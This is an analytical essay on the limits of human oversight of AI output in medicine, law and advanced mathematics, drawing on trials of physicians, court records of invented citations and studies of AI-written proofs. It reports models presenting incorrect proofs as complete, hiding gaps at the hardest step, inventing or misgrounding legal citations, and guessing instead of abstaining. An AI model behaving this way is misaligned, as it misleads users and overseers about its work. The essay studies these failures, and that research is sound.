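In 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi's team in Pakistan ran a randomized trial to find out what happens when a model's advice is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes the trial. Automation bias means accepting a machine's advice with less scrutiny than it deserves. The 44 physicians had all taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians got the original recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

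Graders who didn't know each physician's group scored the diagnostic reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with the original recommendations and 73.3% with the altered ones, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with the original recommendations and 76.1% with the altered ones. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician, so the averages include some physicians who never saw the advice.

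These averages cover all six cases, but only three had errors. If the physicians did equally well on the unaltered cases, scores on the other three must have fallen by about twice the average difference, or 23 to 28 points. That would be a large effect for people who had just taken a course in evaluating AI output.

But automation bias may not fully explain the lower scores. The physicians given altered recommendations could have lost marks because they believed wrong advice, or just because they lacked the correct advice that helped the others. Someone who spotted every error and then worked alone might still have scored lower. The trial shows that wrong advice leads to worse diagnoses than correct advice, but it had no group working without AI, so it can't show how much of the harm came from misplaced trust.

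Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a possible remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. 72 AI-trained physicians judged six cases alongside recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy, plus a percentage and a traffic-light colour showing how reliable each recommendation was. These ratings averaged the judgments of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be quite small.

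The researchers call this a behavioural nudge, but a red light for a particular case also gives the physician information about the answer. The trial can't separate the effect of greater caution from the effect of a second opinion. The second opinion may also have been unusually good, because a model can probably spot errors inserted by a researcher more easily than errors it would have made itself. Models don't all make the same errors, however. In NOHARM, review by a different model scored 2.6 points higher, on average, than a model's review of its own answer.

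Experience only partly protects doctors from wrong advice, at least when they read X-rays. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were simple categories with no explanation, so fluent writing is unlikely to explain the effect.

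*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an automated recommendation when it is harder to verify. It also reports that explanations don't reliably help and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. If raters also defer more when answers are harder to verify, they would wrongly approve answers most often on the questions where a mistaken rating is hardest to discover.

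*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomized trial of a chatbot called PreA in real consultations. A classifier could barely distinguish the clinical notes of physicians who had PreA's help from the notes of those who did not, and their diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. The researchers interpret this as evidence that physicians kept their own judgment and weren't simply adopting the model's output. That's plausible, but the notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly suggested what physicians were going to do anyway, and the comparison doesn't measure how physicians respond when the chatbot makes an error.

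### Errors in drafted replies to patients

Many health systems use language models to draft replies to patients' messages, and a doctor edits each draft before sending it. Biro and colleagues simulated this review in "Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care" (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025), asking 20 primary care physicians to review 18 drafts, four of which contained errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors as a mistyped drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognize urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis as a stomach bug. The child had textbook signs of ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood.

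In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error in the AI-generated drafts they reviewed, and on average they missed two-thirds of the errors. Only five caught the error involving ketoacidosis, and only one physician corrected all four drafts. Yet in a survey afterwards, 90% said the drafts were trustworthy and 75% said they were safe to use.

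For each flawed draft, 35% to 45% of the physicians (seven to nine people) sent it unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four must have edited the draft and left the error in place. An edit is therefore weak evidence that a physician found the error. A developer who used physicians' edits as training data would learn what they wanted changed, but could mistake the errors they left in place for text they approved.

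Lack of knowledge can't explain most of these misses. A primary care physician should know that signs of ketoacidosis in a child require urgent treatment, and noticing a misspelled drug name takes no special expertise. The researchers suggest that the physicians' attention may have slipped because most of the drafts were fine. The result is evidence that experts can be weak reviewers of work they are competent to judge, but we can't infer from it how they would do on questions beyond their knowledge. Most physicians missed errors of both kinds, omissions and false statements, so the contrast between the two is less clear.

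Doctors in real clinics may be more selective than those in the simulation, who had to deal with all 18 drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed computer logs from 75 health professionals in New York and found that they used the drafts 19.4% of the time. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found similarly low uptake in other pilots, where clinicians nearly always needed to edit the drafts before sending them.

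Poor drafts are one likely reason. A Dartmouth team compared model-written replies with real ones, using a collection of 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care physicians, and concluded that doctors may spend longer correcting a draft than writing the reply themselves (Dartmouth, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, 2026). This suggests that doctors' edits and refusals keep some bad drafts from reaching patients. But nobody in these studies of real use counted the errors left in the messages doctors sent, so the miss rate for the drafts they used could be lower than in the simulation or just as high.

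### How laypeople rate medical answers

Developers collect ratings of medical answers from ordinary users as well as physicians, and both can affect training. Shruthi Shekar and colleagues tested how well laypeople judge such answers, in a study later published in *NEJM AI*. They took 150 medical questions with doctors' replies from an online forum and generated another set of replies with GPT-3, a much older model. Four physicians sorted the model's replies by accuracy. Hedrih (2025), in *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice*, reports that participants in three online experiments, each with 100 people, could not reliably tell the model's replies from the doctors'.

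The preprint, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), gives these average ratings:

| Reply | Trustworthiness | Completeness and satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, from the model | 4.26 | 4.03 |
| Inaccurate, from the model | 4.06 | 3.77 |
| From a doctor | 3.85 | 3.55 |

Laypeople trusted the inaccurate replies about as much as the doctors' replies, with no statistically significant difference between the two. They also said they would be likely to follow the potentially harmful advice in the inaccurate replies.

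Such ratings might carry little information about accuracy. The accurate replies scored 0.20 higher on trustworthiness than the inaccurate ones, but individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.96. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen accurate reply would outscore a randomly chosen inaccurate one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This estimate is rough because real ratings have a limited range and don't follow a bell curve exactly, and people comparing two replies to the same question might do better. But if 56% is about right, a reward model would need a lot of data to learn accuracy from lay ratings, and any consistent preference for a certain style could easily outweigh the small preference for accuracy.

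The comparison with doctors is less informative. As Hedrih points out, the doctors on the forum were volunteers and may have written short, useful replies without trying to be thorough. The ratings therefore don't show that laypeople prefer a model's mistaken answers to a doctor's best answers.

### How far physicians agree with one another

All of these studies rely on physicians to decide the right answer. If physicians disagreed widely, a model could lose marks for an answer that another competent doctor would accept. The experts in NOHARM mostly agreed. On actions that were clearly appropriate or inappropriate, the three ratings fell within two points of each other 95.5% of the time, and in 84% of cases they were identical or almost identical.

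The 95.5% figure slightly overstates how much the physicians agreed. It counts ratings of 7, 8 and 9 as agreement, so three physicians can "agree" about an action even if one thinks leaving it out would cause mild harm, another moderate harm and the third severe harm. The figure also excludes the uncertain actions in the middle of the scale, where disagreement seems most likely. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that judgments of severe harm are noisy, which is why they required all three physicians to give that rating.

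The team's choice of cases also favoured agreement. A case entered the benchmark only if every specialist who reviewed it approved both the case and the recommended advice. Reviewers had made small changes to the advice or added missing details in 61% of cases. Requiring unanimous approval is sensible when fallible experts write the answer key, but it removes the cases where good doctors would give different advice. Agreement is probably lower on unselected questions from patients.

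*First, do NOHARM* also reports a kappa of 0.784 between physicians who judged how fully an answer covered the actions in the key. They did not judge whether those actions were good medicine. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning agreement no better than chance. The automatic grader agreed with the physicians slightly more closely than they agreed with each other, at 0.804. So a model can apply a checklist about as consistently as a physician can, once an expert has written it.

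The level of agreement suggests that specialists can identify many errors when they have enough time, a clear question and a list of actions to consider. Such conditions take a lot of work to provide. NOHARM used 12,747 ratings for its 100 cases, about 127 per case. A doctor checking a draft between appointments works in very different conditions, and so might a doctor paid to rate answers quickly.

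### What planted errors can show

Researchers plant errors so that they know how many there are, including the ones nobody notices. They can also make a fair comparison by giving one group correct advice and another group wrong advice on the same case. This is why Qazi's team could attribute the change in scores to the change in advice.

The choice of errors is harder to justify, because the result depends on how obvious each one is. A mistyped drug name is a different test from a subtly inappropriate dose. An inserted error might also be easier to notice because it contradicts the rest of the model's reasoning, whereas a model that has made its own mistake may build a consistent argument around it. Biro's 67% miss rate therefore applies to the four errors and 20 physicians in that study, and we can't multiply it by NOHARM's harm rates to estimate how many dangerous answers would reach patients.

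How often errors were planted also matters. They appeared in half of the cases in Qazi's trials, 30% of the later mammograms in the radiology study and 22% of Biro's drafts, whereas the best systems in NOHARM made potentially severe errors in only about 3% of cases. If reviewers relax as a tool becomes more reliable, as Biro and colleagues suggest, they could miss a larger share of the errors from a better model, even though it makes fewer.

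Wen and colleagues found that training can make a model's own errors more convincing. Planted errors also don't change in this way, so a physician's success at catching them may overstate how well the same physician would catch errors from a model trained on physicians' approval. A more direct test would collect a model's natural errors on medical questions before and after training on ratings, and measure how often physicians approved each set. None of these medical studies did that.

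## Law: invented citations and the lawyers who check them

Lawyers argue from earlier court decisions and cite each one they rely on. A clerk with a database could catch some errors in these citations, but only a lawyer would notice others.

### Five ways to get a citation wrong

A typical American citation is *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993). The decision begins on page 762 of volume 997 of a reporter, a published series of court decisions. The relevant passage is on page 767, and the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit decided the case in 1993. Any of these details can be wrong while the rest are right. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) sorted the errors they found in court filings into five types. The table lists them roughly from easiest to hardest for a person to catch.

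| Error | Example | How to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | A volume and page in a reporter that doesn't exist | Look up the citation |
| Wrong name | "Boone v. Vinson" with the reference for *Cinel v. Connick* | Look up the citation and compare names |
| Misquotation | "resides within those exclusions" for "falls within those carve-outs" | Search the decision for the words |
| Wrong page | Page 511 for page 514 | Find a copy with the official page numbers |
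| Misgrounding | A real case cited for a rule it doesn't contain | Read the decision and judge what it means |

Someone with no legal training could catch most invented cases, wrong names and misquotations, given enough time and a complete database. A reader who misses one probably lacked time or access, or didn't look. But a reader can have the whole decision open and still miss misgrounding, which is citing a real source for a claim it doesn't support. Judges summarize the losing side's arguments, describe rules they are about to reject and discuss questions they don't decide. The reader has to separate this from the holding, the court's ruling on the legal question.

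Access to case law depends partly on the country. Liu and colleagues report that the official database of US federal court records charges by the page and that commercial services can bill up to $100 per query. CourtListener, a free alternative run by a nonprofit, doesn't have every case. Canada has a free public database of judgments from all its courts, and one Canadian tribunal remarked that checking whether a case exists takes only a simple search.

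### How often ChatGPT invents cases

Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight versions of ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 in late 2023 to GPT-5.1 in late 2025, each the default for free users at the time. The team wrote the requests by working backwards from real filings that contained AI errors. One asks for an objection, with relevant cases, to a judge's recommendation not to waive a plaintiff's court fees. The resulting documents contained over 8,000 citations, which the team checked in CourtListener and the commercial database Westlaw. A citation counted as invented if the case didn't exist or if the name and reference belonged to different cases.

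About 25% of the citations from GPT-3.5 were invented. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o, released in mid-2024, but was 6.57% for GPT-5.1. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). These are minimum error rates, because a real case cited for a point it doesn't support passed the test. The requests may also be harder than average, since they came from filings that had already gone wrong. That affects the rates more than the comparison between versions, because all versions received the same requests.

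Newer versions also put more citations in each document and cited less famous cases. Courts had cited the median case from GPT-3.5 more than 500 times, compared with as few as 105 times for GPT-4o. Obscure cases can make an argument more specific, but they are harder to check because free databases are more likely to lack them. Still, obscurity doesn't seem to explain why GPT-5.1 invented more citations than GPT-4o, since the GPT-4o versions cited the most obscure cases.

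Even a low rate adds up over a long document. If each of 30 citations has an independent probability p of being invented, the probability of at least one invention is 1 − (1 − p)³⁰. This is about 31% at the rate for the best GPT-4o version and 87% at the rate for GPT-5.1. Inventions probably aren't independent, because a model that lacks real cases on some question may invent several at once. If they cluster, fewer documents contain an invention for the same average rate, but each affected document contains more of them on average.

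By the same calculation, a lawyer who caught nine out of ten of GPT-5.1's invented citations would still leave at least one in about 18% of 30-citation documents. Getting that share below 1% would require catching about 99.5% of them. If two of the 30 citations are invented, which is about average at a rate of 6.57%, a spot check of five chosen at random will miss both 69% of the time. A rater with ten minutes per document may well have time for only a spot check like this, whatever their legal training.

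### Research tools that search the law

Legal publishers have tried to solve the problem with retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a database for relevant documents and gives them to a language model along with the user's question. Some publishers claimed that this avoided or eliminated hallucinations (false statements by the model). *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested three such products in spring 2024 on 202 legal questions registered publicly beforehand.

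| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | about 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | about 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 17% |

All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without a database. The products have since changed, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, but the errors show what retrieval does and doesn't fix. In one answer, Westlaw's tool cited a Supreme Court decision for the opposite of what the Court held. Lexis+ AI presented a rule about searching cars as current law and cited the decision that had overruled it. A reader who only clicked the link would find a real case on the right subject. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to spot.

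Weak oversight would be expected to produce this pattern, in which the errors are where a hurried reader won't see them. But the pattern can also arise without training on ratings, because a system that finds real documents and writes about them will tend to misinterpret some of them, whoever rated the model's answers.

The results depend heavily on how Magesh and colleagues define a hallucination. They count any answer that contains a false statement or cites a source that doesn't support the claim. A correct answer that cites the wrong case is therefore a hallucination, while a correct answer with no citation is only incomplete. When LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked citations, it used the word more narrowly, to mean citing documents that don't exist, and its tool did generally link to real ones. Magesh and colleagues reply that, by this standard, a tool could cite *Brown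 v. Board of Education* in answer to every question and never hallucinate. That seems to me a fair criticism of the marketing, but their own definition has problems too.

One false detail makes a whole answer count as a hallucination, so longer answers are more likely to be counted. Answers from Westlaw's tool averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. If errors were spread evenly through the text, cutting the Westlaw answers to 219 words would lower their rate from 33% to about 22%, which removes most of the gap between the two tools. Citing an overruled case also counts as an error, even when the case would help a lawyer start their research, and Magesh and colleagues acknowledge that support for a claim can be a matter of degree. They deliberately chose difficult questions, so the rates don't describe everyday use. A fourth rater, who independently scored 48 of the answers, agreed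 with the original labels 85.4% of the time, which is respectable for legal work but still leaves some labels in dispute.

The tools did best on the 22 questions that contained a false premise. One asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight meant for someone's solar panels. Sycophancy contributed to 6% of the hallucinations from Lexis+ AI, 3% of those from Ask Practical Law AI and none of those from Westlaw's tool. These results are some evidence against the idea that models readily accept a user's mistakes about law. However, 22 questions is a small sample, and a refusal counted as correct if it mentioned that the tool had found no relevant sources.

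Errors from tools of this kind still reach the courts. *Handling Hallucinations* (UNC Law Library, 2026) points to a 2026 decision by the Sixth Circuit federal appeals court. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that in October 2026 another federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal claims from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

A newer test, *VLAIR* (2025) by the benchmarking company Vals AI, compared lawyers with ChatGPT and three specialist products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, on 200 US legal research questions. A US law firm supplied the lawyers, who answered without generative AI, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). Half the overall score was for accuracy, which required a correct answer with no incorrect elements. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025)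 reports that all four products scored within four points of each other and did at least as well as the lawyers. In a press release on Business Wire, Alexi reported 80% accuracy for its own product and 71% for the lawyers.

If practising lawyers get more than a quarter of such questions wrong, a lawyer's unaided opinion is a poor standard for grading a model's answers. Lawyers might still be good at checking an answer with its sources in front of them, which Vals AI didn't measure. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* reports that the market leaders were all missing from the product comparison, and Artificial Lawyer reports that at least one major vendor took part and then withheld its results. A company that expects a bad score has a reason to withhold it, so the published results may make the industry's products look better than they are.

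### Whether lawyers catch the errors

*AI Hallucination Cases*, a database by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, lists court decisions about material invented by AI. It includes a case only if a court found or implied that a party had relied on such material, apart from a few judicial decisions where AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. The database had 1,455 cases in mid-May 2026 and 2,203 by 19 October, according to Demir, with 1,264 of them from 2026. Nobody knows how many filings used AI, so these counts can't be converted into error rates.

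In 933 of the 2,203 cases (42%), someone cited a real authority for a claim it didn't support. That is a large share for an error that is hard to see, possibly because a judge who discovers an invented case then reads the other citations closely. The entry for *Mata v. Avianca*, the New York case that made the problem famous in 2023, lists ten instances of invented case law, seven of misrepresented case law and one of false quotation.

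The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that the people responsible include lawyers and people representing themselves, and that they mostly used ordinary chatbots. Liu and colleagues find that self-represented people account for a growing share each year. They often have no commercial database and may not know that a chatbot can invent a case. Professionals have fewer excuses, but Straight Arrow News' *Is it real or is it AI?* describes two federal judges who issued rulings containing AI errors. The National Law Review's *Don’t Let Your Lawyer’s AI Problem Become Yours* reports that a federal prosecutor with thirty years' experience resigned after filing a brief with fabricated quotations.

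Lawyers who file invented citations tend to attribute them to haste or misplaced trust. A South Carolina lawyer with forty years' experience, rushing to finish a motion over a weekend, asked Microsoft's chatbot for supporting cases and never checked that they existed. Liu and colleagues report that several lawyers have told courts they lacked time to check citations. In Kansas, one lawyer used ChatGPT to help write briefs that contained errors, and three colleagues signed them without checking.

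Some lawyers relied on the model to check its own output. The lawyers in *Mata*, whose research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases, stood by their citations when the court questioned them. They then submitted copies of the supposed decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. In a Louisiana case from 2026, a law clerk caught fabricated quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reading it. The judge found seven quotations in it that were false or misrepresented.

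Penalties have risen, but lawyers still file invented citations. The fine in *Mata* was $5,000. In 2026 the Sixth Circuit fined two lawyers $15,000 each and said that lawyers must personally read and verify everything they cite. KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) reports that a federal court ordered an Oregon lawyer to pay $109,700, possibly a record. In a New York case, after a lawyer kept filing false citations, the court ended the case by entering judgment against the lawyer's client.

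Most of these lawyers had the training to recognize a real case and a strong personal reason to look up the ones they cited. Their failures suggest that hiring lawyers as raters wouldn't by itself keep invented cases out of the approved answers. The raters would also need a case-law database and enough time to use it. But Charlotin's database leaves out lawyers who found an invented case and deleted it, as well as those whose misgrounded citations the judge also missed, so we can't use it to calculate a false-approval rate for lawyers.

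*AI-Powered Lawyering*, a randomized trial led by Daniel Schwarcz and Sam Manning, gave upper-level law students six legal tasks. They worked without AI, with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, or with Vincent AI, a research tool that retrieves legal sources. Both AI systems substantially improved the work on four of the six tasks, according to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025). LawNext reports that 127 students took part. Clio, which now sells Vincent, gives 137 for the published version in *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?*

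AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026) reports that the finished work of students with Vincent AI contained about as many hallucinations as that of students without AI, but o1-preview introduced new ones. So some errors from o1-preview got past students who were free to edit what they submitted. We can't tell what share they caught without knowing how many errors the model gave them. Vincent AI may have made few errors, or students may have removed most of them. Students may also check less well than experienced lawyers, although the court cases are a reason not to assume so.

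### How well AI systems check citations

Software might check briefs when lawyers don't. Liu and colleagues built a test from 1,000 excerpts of federal appeal briefs filed before 2022, when few lawyers could have used a language model. They planted errors in half of the excerpts and added to the test 300 statements that older models had written about what a case decided. AI systems searched for the errors with access to CourtListener and the web, and a limit of 30 steps per excerpt. The table gives the share of each type of error that three of the systems found.

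| Error | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| Wrong name | 100% | 100% | 49% |
| Misquotation | 95% | 79% | 31% |
| Wrong page | 53% | 19% | 19% |
| Misgrounding | 83% | 60% | 46% |

The perfect scores on invented cases probably overstate how well these systems would do in practice. The planted cases were cited to reporters that don't exist, whereas a model can easily imitate the format of a real citation. The systems did poorly on page numbers mostly because many official page numbers are available only in commercial databases. Misgrounding is hard even when the system has the full decision, because it may still misread it.

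False alarms are a serious problem. Only 41% of the passages that GPT-5 flagged contained an error. For Claude Code, a commercial coding agent running Claude Opus 4.8, the figure was 76%, but it found only 63% of the errors, while GPT-5 found 84%. About a quarter of the citations in the benchmark are wrong. If only one in fifteen were wrong and the systems otherwise performed the same, roughly 13% of GPT-5's flags and 41% of Claude Code's would be correct. About seven out of eight GPT-5 warnings would then be mistaken, and a lawyer might soon stop reading them.

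Many false alarms came from gaps in CourtListener, the free database. The test included 132 correct citations that couldn't be found in CourtListener. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as errors and GPT-5 flagged 25%. GPT-5 confirmed 40 of the 132 through other sources, such as later decisions that cited the same case. But it reached its 30-step limit on 29.5% of excerpts, even though the typical excerpt had only two citations, while one of the briefs the team collected had over 1,000.

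The systems also found more than ten mistakes by the original lawyers. Most were typing errors, but one brief misquoted "so abstract and sweeping" as "so theoretical and broad". Lawyers evidently misquoted cases before they had chatbots, so an error in a modern filing isn't proof that a model made it.

The 300 statements from older models show that agreement between answers is a poor substitute for checking. The researchers who collected them had asked each model the same question twice and counted consistent answers as correct, which made 115 of the 300 correct. Liu and colleagues compared the statements with the decisions in Westlaw and could confirm only 42.

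### When none of the available cases fits

Lawyers often need to know when no case supports a point. Demir tested whether models recognize this, using CaseHOLD, a dataset of passages from US court opinions. Each passage cites a case, and the model picks from five similar options the holding the court attributed to that case. Demir added a sixth option, "none", and in 1,670 of the 5,314 questions replaced the correct holding with one from another case, so "none" was correct.

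Six general-purpose language models were tested on questions where no holding was right, and they still picked one between 38% of the time (Gemini 3.8 Flash) and 86% of the time (GPT-4o-mini). When there was a correct holding, they wrongly chose "none" less than 8% of the time. These were inexpensive models at low reasoning settings, so stronger models might do better. The test also covers only one kind of missing authority and doesn't include cases that a later court has overruled.

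Demir thinks the models guess because their training and evaluation reward answering more than abstaining, an incentive that careless raters can also create. In a further experiment, Demir trained the small model Qwen3-8B on 10,000 questions with the correct answers, including "none" where appropriate. Before training, the model chose "none" on most questions, including 58% of those with a correct holding. Training corrected this excessive caution and raised overall accuracy from 44% to 75%. But when no holding was correct, the trained model wrongly picked one 38% of the time, up from 22%, even though every answer in the training data was right. This was a single training run, so the exact figures are uncertain.

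Demir also tested decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, picked a wrong holding on 30% of the questions where none of the listed holdings was right. It also chose "none" on 26% of the questions that did list the correct holding, so a lawyer using it would often search for a case that was already on the list.

Combining two models worked better. Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if the decision model pplx-decider gave the same one, and sent disagreements to a person. Wrong citations fell from 18.4% of all questions to 9.4%, while unnecessary reviews, in which the correct holding had been available, rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong citation is than a wasted search. If a wrong citation is ten times worse, the best policy for most pairs of models sends more than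 half of the questions to a person and cuts wrong citations to about 2% or less.

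## Advanced mathematics: proofs that few people can check

A program can quickly check the final answer to some mathematics problems, but checking the argument takes a reader who knows the subject. When a competition asks for a number, a model may get it right by spotting a pattern in small cases, and a program that checks only the answer will still mark it correct. In research mathematics, only a handful of specialists may be able to check the argument. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which presents a model's attempts at ten research problems, OpenAI acknowledged that correctness "is hard to establish without expert review".

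Researchers can therefore keep the model and the problem the same, and compare answers that are easy to check with proofs that are not.

### Right answers with faulty proofs

By early 2025, leading models did about as well as top human competitors in contests that ask only for a number. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, which require full proofs. Each model tried each problem four times. Two judges with experience at or near national-team level independently marked every solution out of 7, using a scheme the researchers had written. The best model, a version of DeepSeek-R1 from May 2025, averaged 12.6 points out of 42, or 30%. Seven of the eleven scored below 5%.

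Human contestants usually know when they have failed, but the models nearly always claimed to have solved the problem. The judges noted only two clear exceptions, both attempts by OpenAI's o3 at the same problem. Some models called a crucial step "trivial" and skipped it. Others checked a pattern for small numbers and asserted that it always held.

Developers often teach models to put the final answer in a box so that a program can find and check it. This training probably led to odd behavior like QwQ's on one problem, where the model correctly worked out that all even numbers satisfied the condition, but then reasoned that it should box only the number 2.

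*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) compared proofs and final answers on the same problems, which largely deals with the objection that olympiad problems may just be harder than those in numerical contests. The problems had known final answers, and people read the arguments in the solutions that got the answer right. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its accuracy when a valid proof was also required, and o3 lost almost 30%. The two models had similar scores on final answers alone, so anyone using the automatic check would have thought them about equally good.

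Weak oversight would produce a gap like this, but so would almost any kind of training, because a valid proof takes more than a correct answer. The difference between the two models is more informative because both faced the same task, so something about how their developers built them made one much better at supporting its answers. Outsiders don't know whether the cause was better checking of proofs during training.

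The wider collection has 5,062 proofs by six models, mostly for high-school competition problems. The models admitted failure in only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, and o3 wrote 109 of those. o3, the model with the large gap between answers and proofs, was therefore also the most willing to say it was stuck, but it still usually presented its incorrect proofs as correct.

### How reliably experts mark proofs

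The 13 judges who marked these proofs had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stage of selection for it. Two of them marked about 10% of the proofs independently, and they agreed on 90.4%. If each judge errs at random with probability p, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²,

which gives p ≈ 5%. Dekoninck and colleagues consider this a low level of noise.

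The false-approval rate could be higher than 5%, because most disagreements arose when one judge overlooked an error. Suppose judges never reject a valid proof but approve a wrong one at rate f. About 57% of the proofs were wrong, so two judges would disagree on 0.57 × 2f(1 − f) of all proofs. Setting this equal to the 9.6% disagreement rate gives f ≈ 9%. Even that could be too low, because judges who tend to miss the same errors disagree less often.

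These judges also had official solutions to many of the problems and could decline to mark a proof they found too convoluted. After the first several hundred proofs, they got a list of possible flaws from the model o4-mini. A rater without such help would probably miss more flaws.

Models have become much better at this kind of marking. In the Olympiad study, o3-mini gave its own solutions an average of 19.5 points out of 42, even with the marking scheme and a correct solution to refer to. Human judges gave the same solutions an average of 0.9. In the later study, GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict on 89.3% of proofs, about as often as a second person did. But most models were worse at judging their own work than that of other models. o3 correctly judged 77% of its own proofs and 85–88% of those by three other models. A laboratory that has a model check its own proofs may therefore miss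 errors that a different model would catch.

### Research problems in 2026

First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, tests AI systems on problems that its contributors have solved but not published, so the models cannot have seen the solutions. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports results, now mainly of historical interest, from a June 2026 test of four systems on ten problems. Expert referees judged 39 proofs without knowing which system had written them. The editors passed 17, rating five as essentially flawless and 12 as needing minor revisions. They rated three as needing major revisions and rejected 19.

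*Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that the best system passed six of the ten problems. It might have passed a seventh if a technical fault hadn't stopped it from producing a proof.

The project's October results were better still. First Proof (2026) reports that the top system, ProofCouncil, solved nine of ten new problems. ProofCouncil is a harness, which is software that calls AI models many times and has them check the work. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven without a harness, for a total of $36. A system built on the openly available model Kimi K3 solved none.

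This much progress in a year would be surprising if weak oversight firmly limited how well models can write proofs, since human experts have presumably not become much better at reading them. A weaker version of the hypothesis is still plausible, because developers may have found better ways to check proofs in training, or models may have learned to reason well on problems with checkable answers and then applied that skill to proofs.

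Models may also have become more likely to report failure. In June, they described at least five of the 19 rejected proofs as only partial solutions, compared with fewer than 7% of the incorrect solutions in the 2025 collection. The sample is tiny and the instructions differed. None of these five came from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro without a harness, perhaps because it was prompted not to stop until it had a complete proof.

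The October test also took marks off for incorrect answers to give systems a reason to leave a problem blank, whereas careless raters reward guessing. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) shows that Siege, Anthropic's entry, left some problems unanswered.

### Where the errors were

In the June test, Abouzaid and colleagues noticed that the AI-written proofs often gave great detail on routine steps and little on the hardest ones.

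| Field | Flaw in the proof | What a reader would need to do |
|---|---|---|
| Metric geometry | Quoted a theorem almost identical to the one it had to prove, from a paper that doesn't contain it | Open the paper |
| Discrete probability | Took two key results from sources that don't contain them | Read the sources |
| Von Neumann algebras | Invented a definition of the central concept | Know the real definition |
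| Matroid theory | Presented an unproved claim as an established fact | Know the literature and try to prove the claim |
| Stochastic equations | Applied a result everywhere, although it allows exceptions | Realize that the exceptions matter here |

Several of these errors are misgrounding, as in the legal filings. The last is harder to see. The proof was presented as complete, and the faulty step was even identified as the key point, but the theorem cited for that step doesn't quite cover it. All three referees rejected the proof, but the editors thought a non-expert would have trouble isolating the error.

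The weak-oversight hypothesis predicts that errors will be hidden at the hardest step of a proof, since a rater who can't follow that step can still admire the careful work around it. But a model that can solve only the easy parts of a problem will also have a gap at the hard part, whoever rated it. As in medicine, only comparing models before and after training on ratings could distinguish between these explanations.

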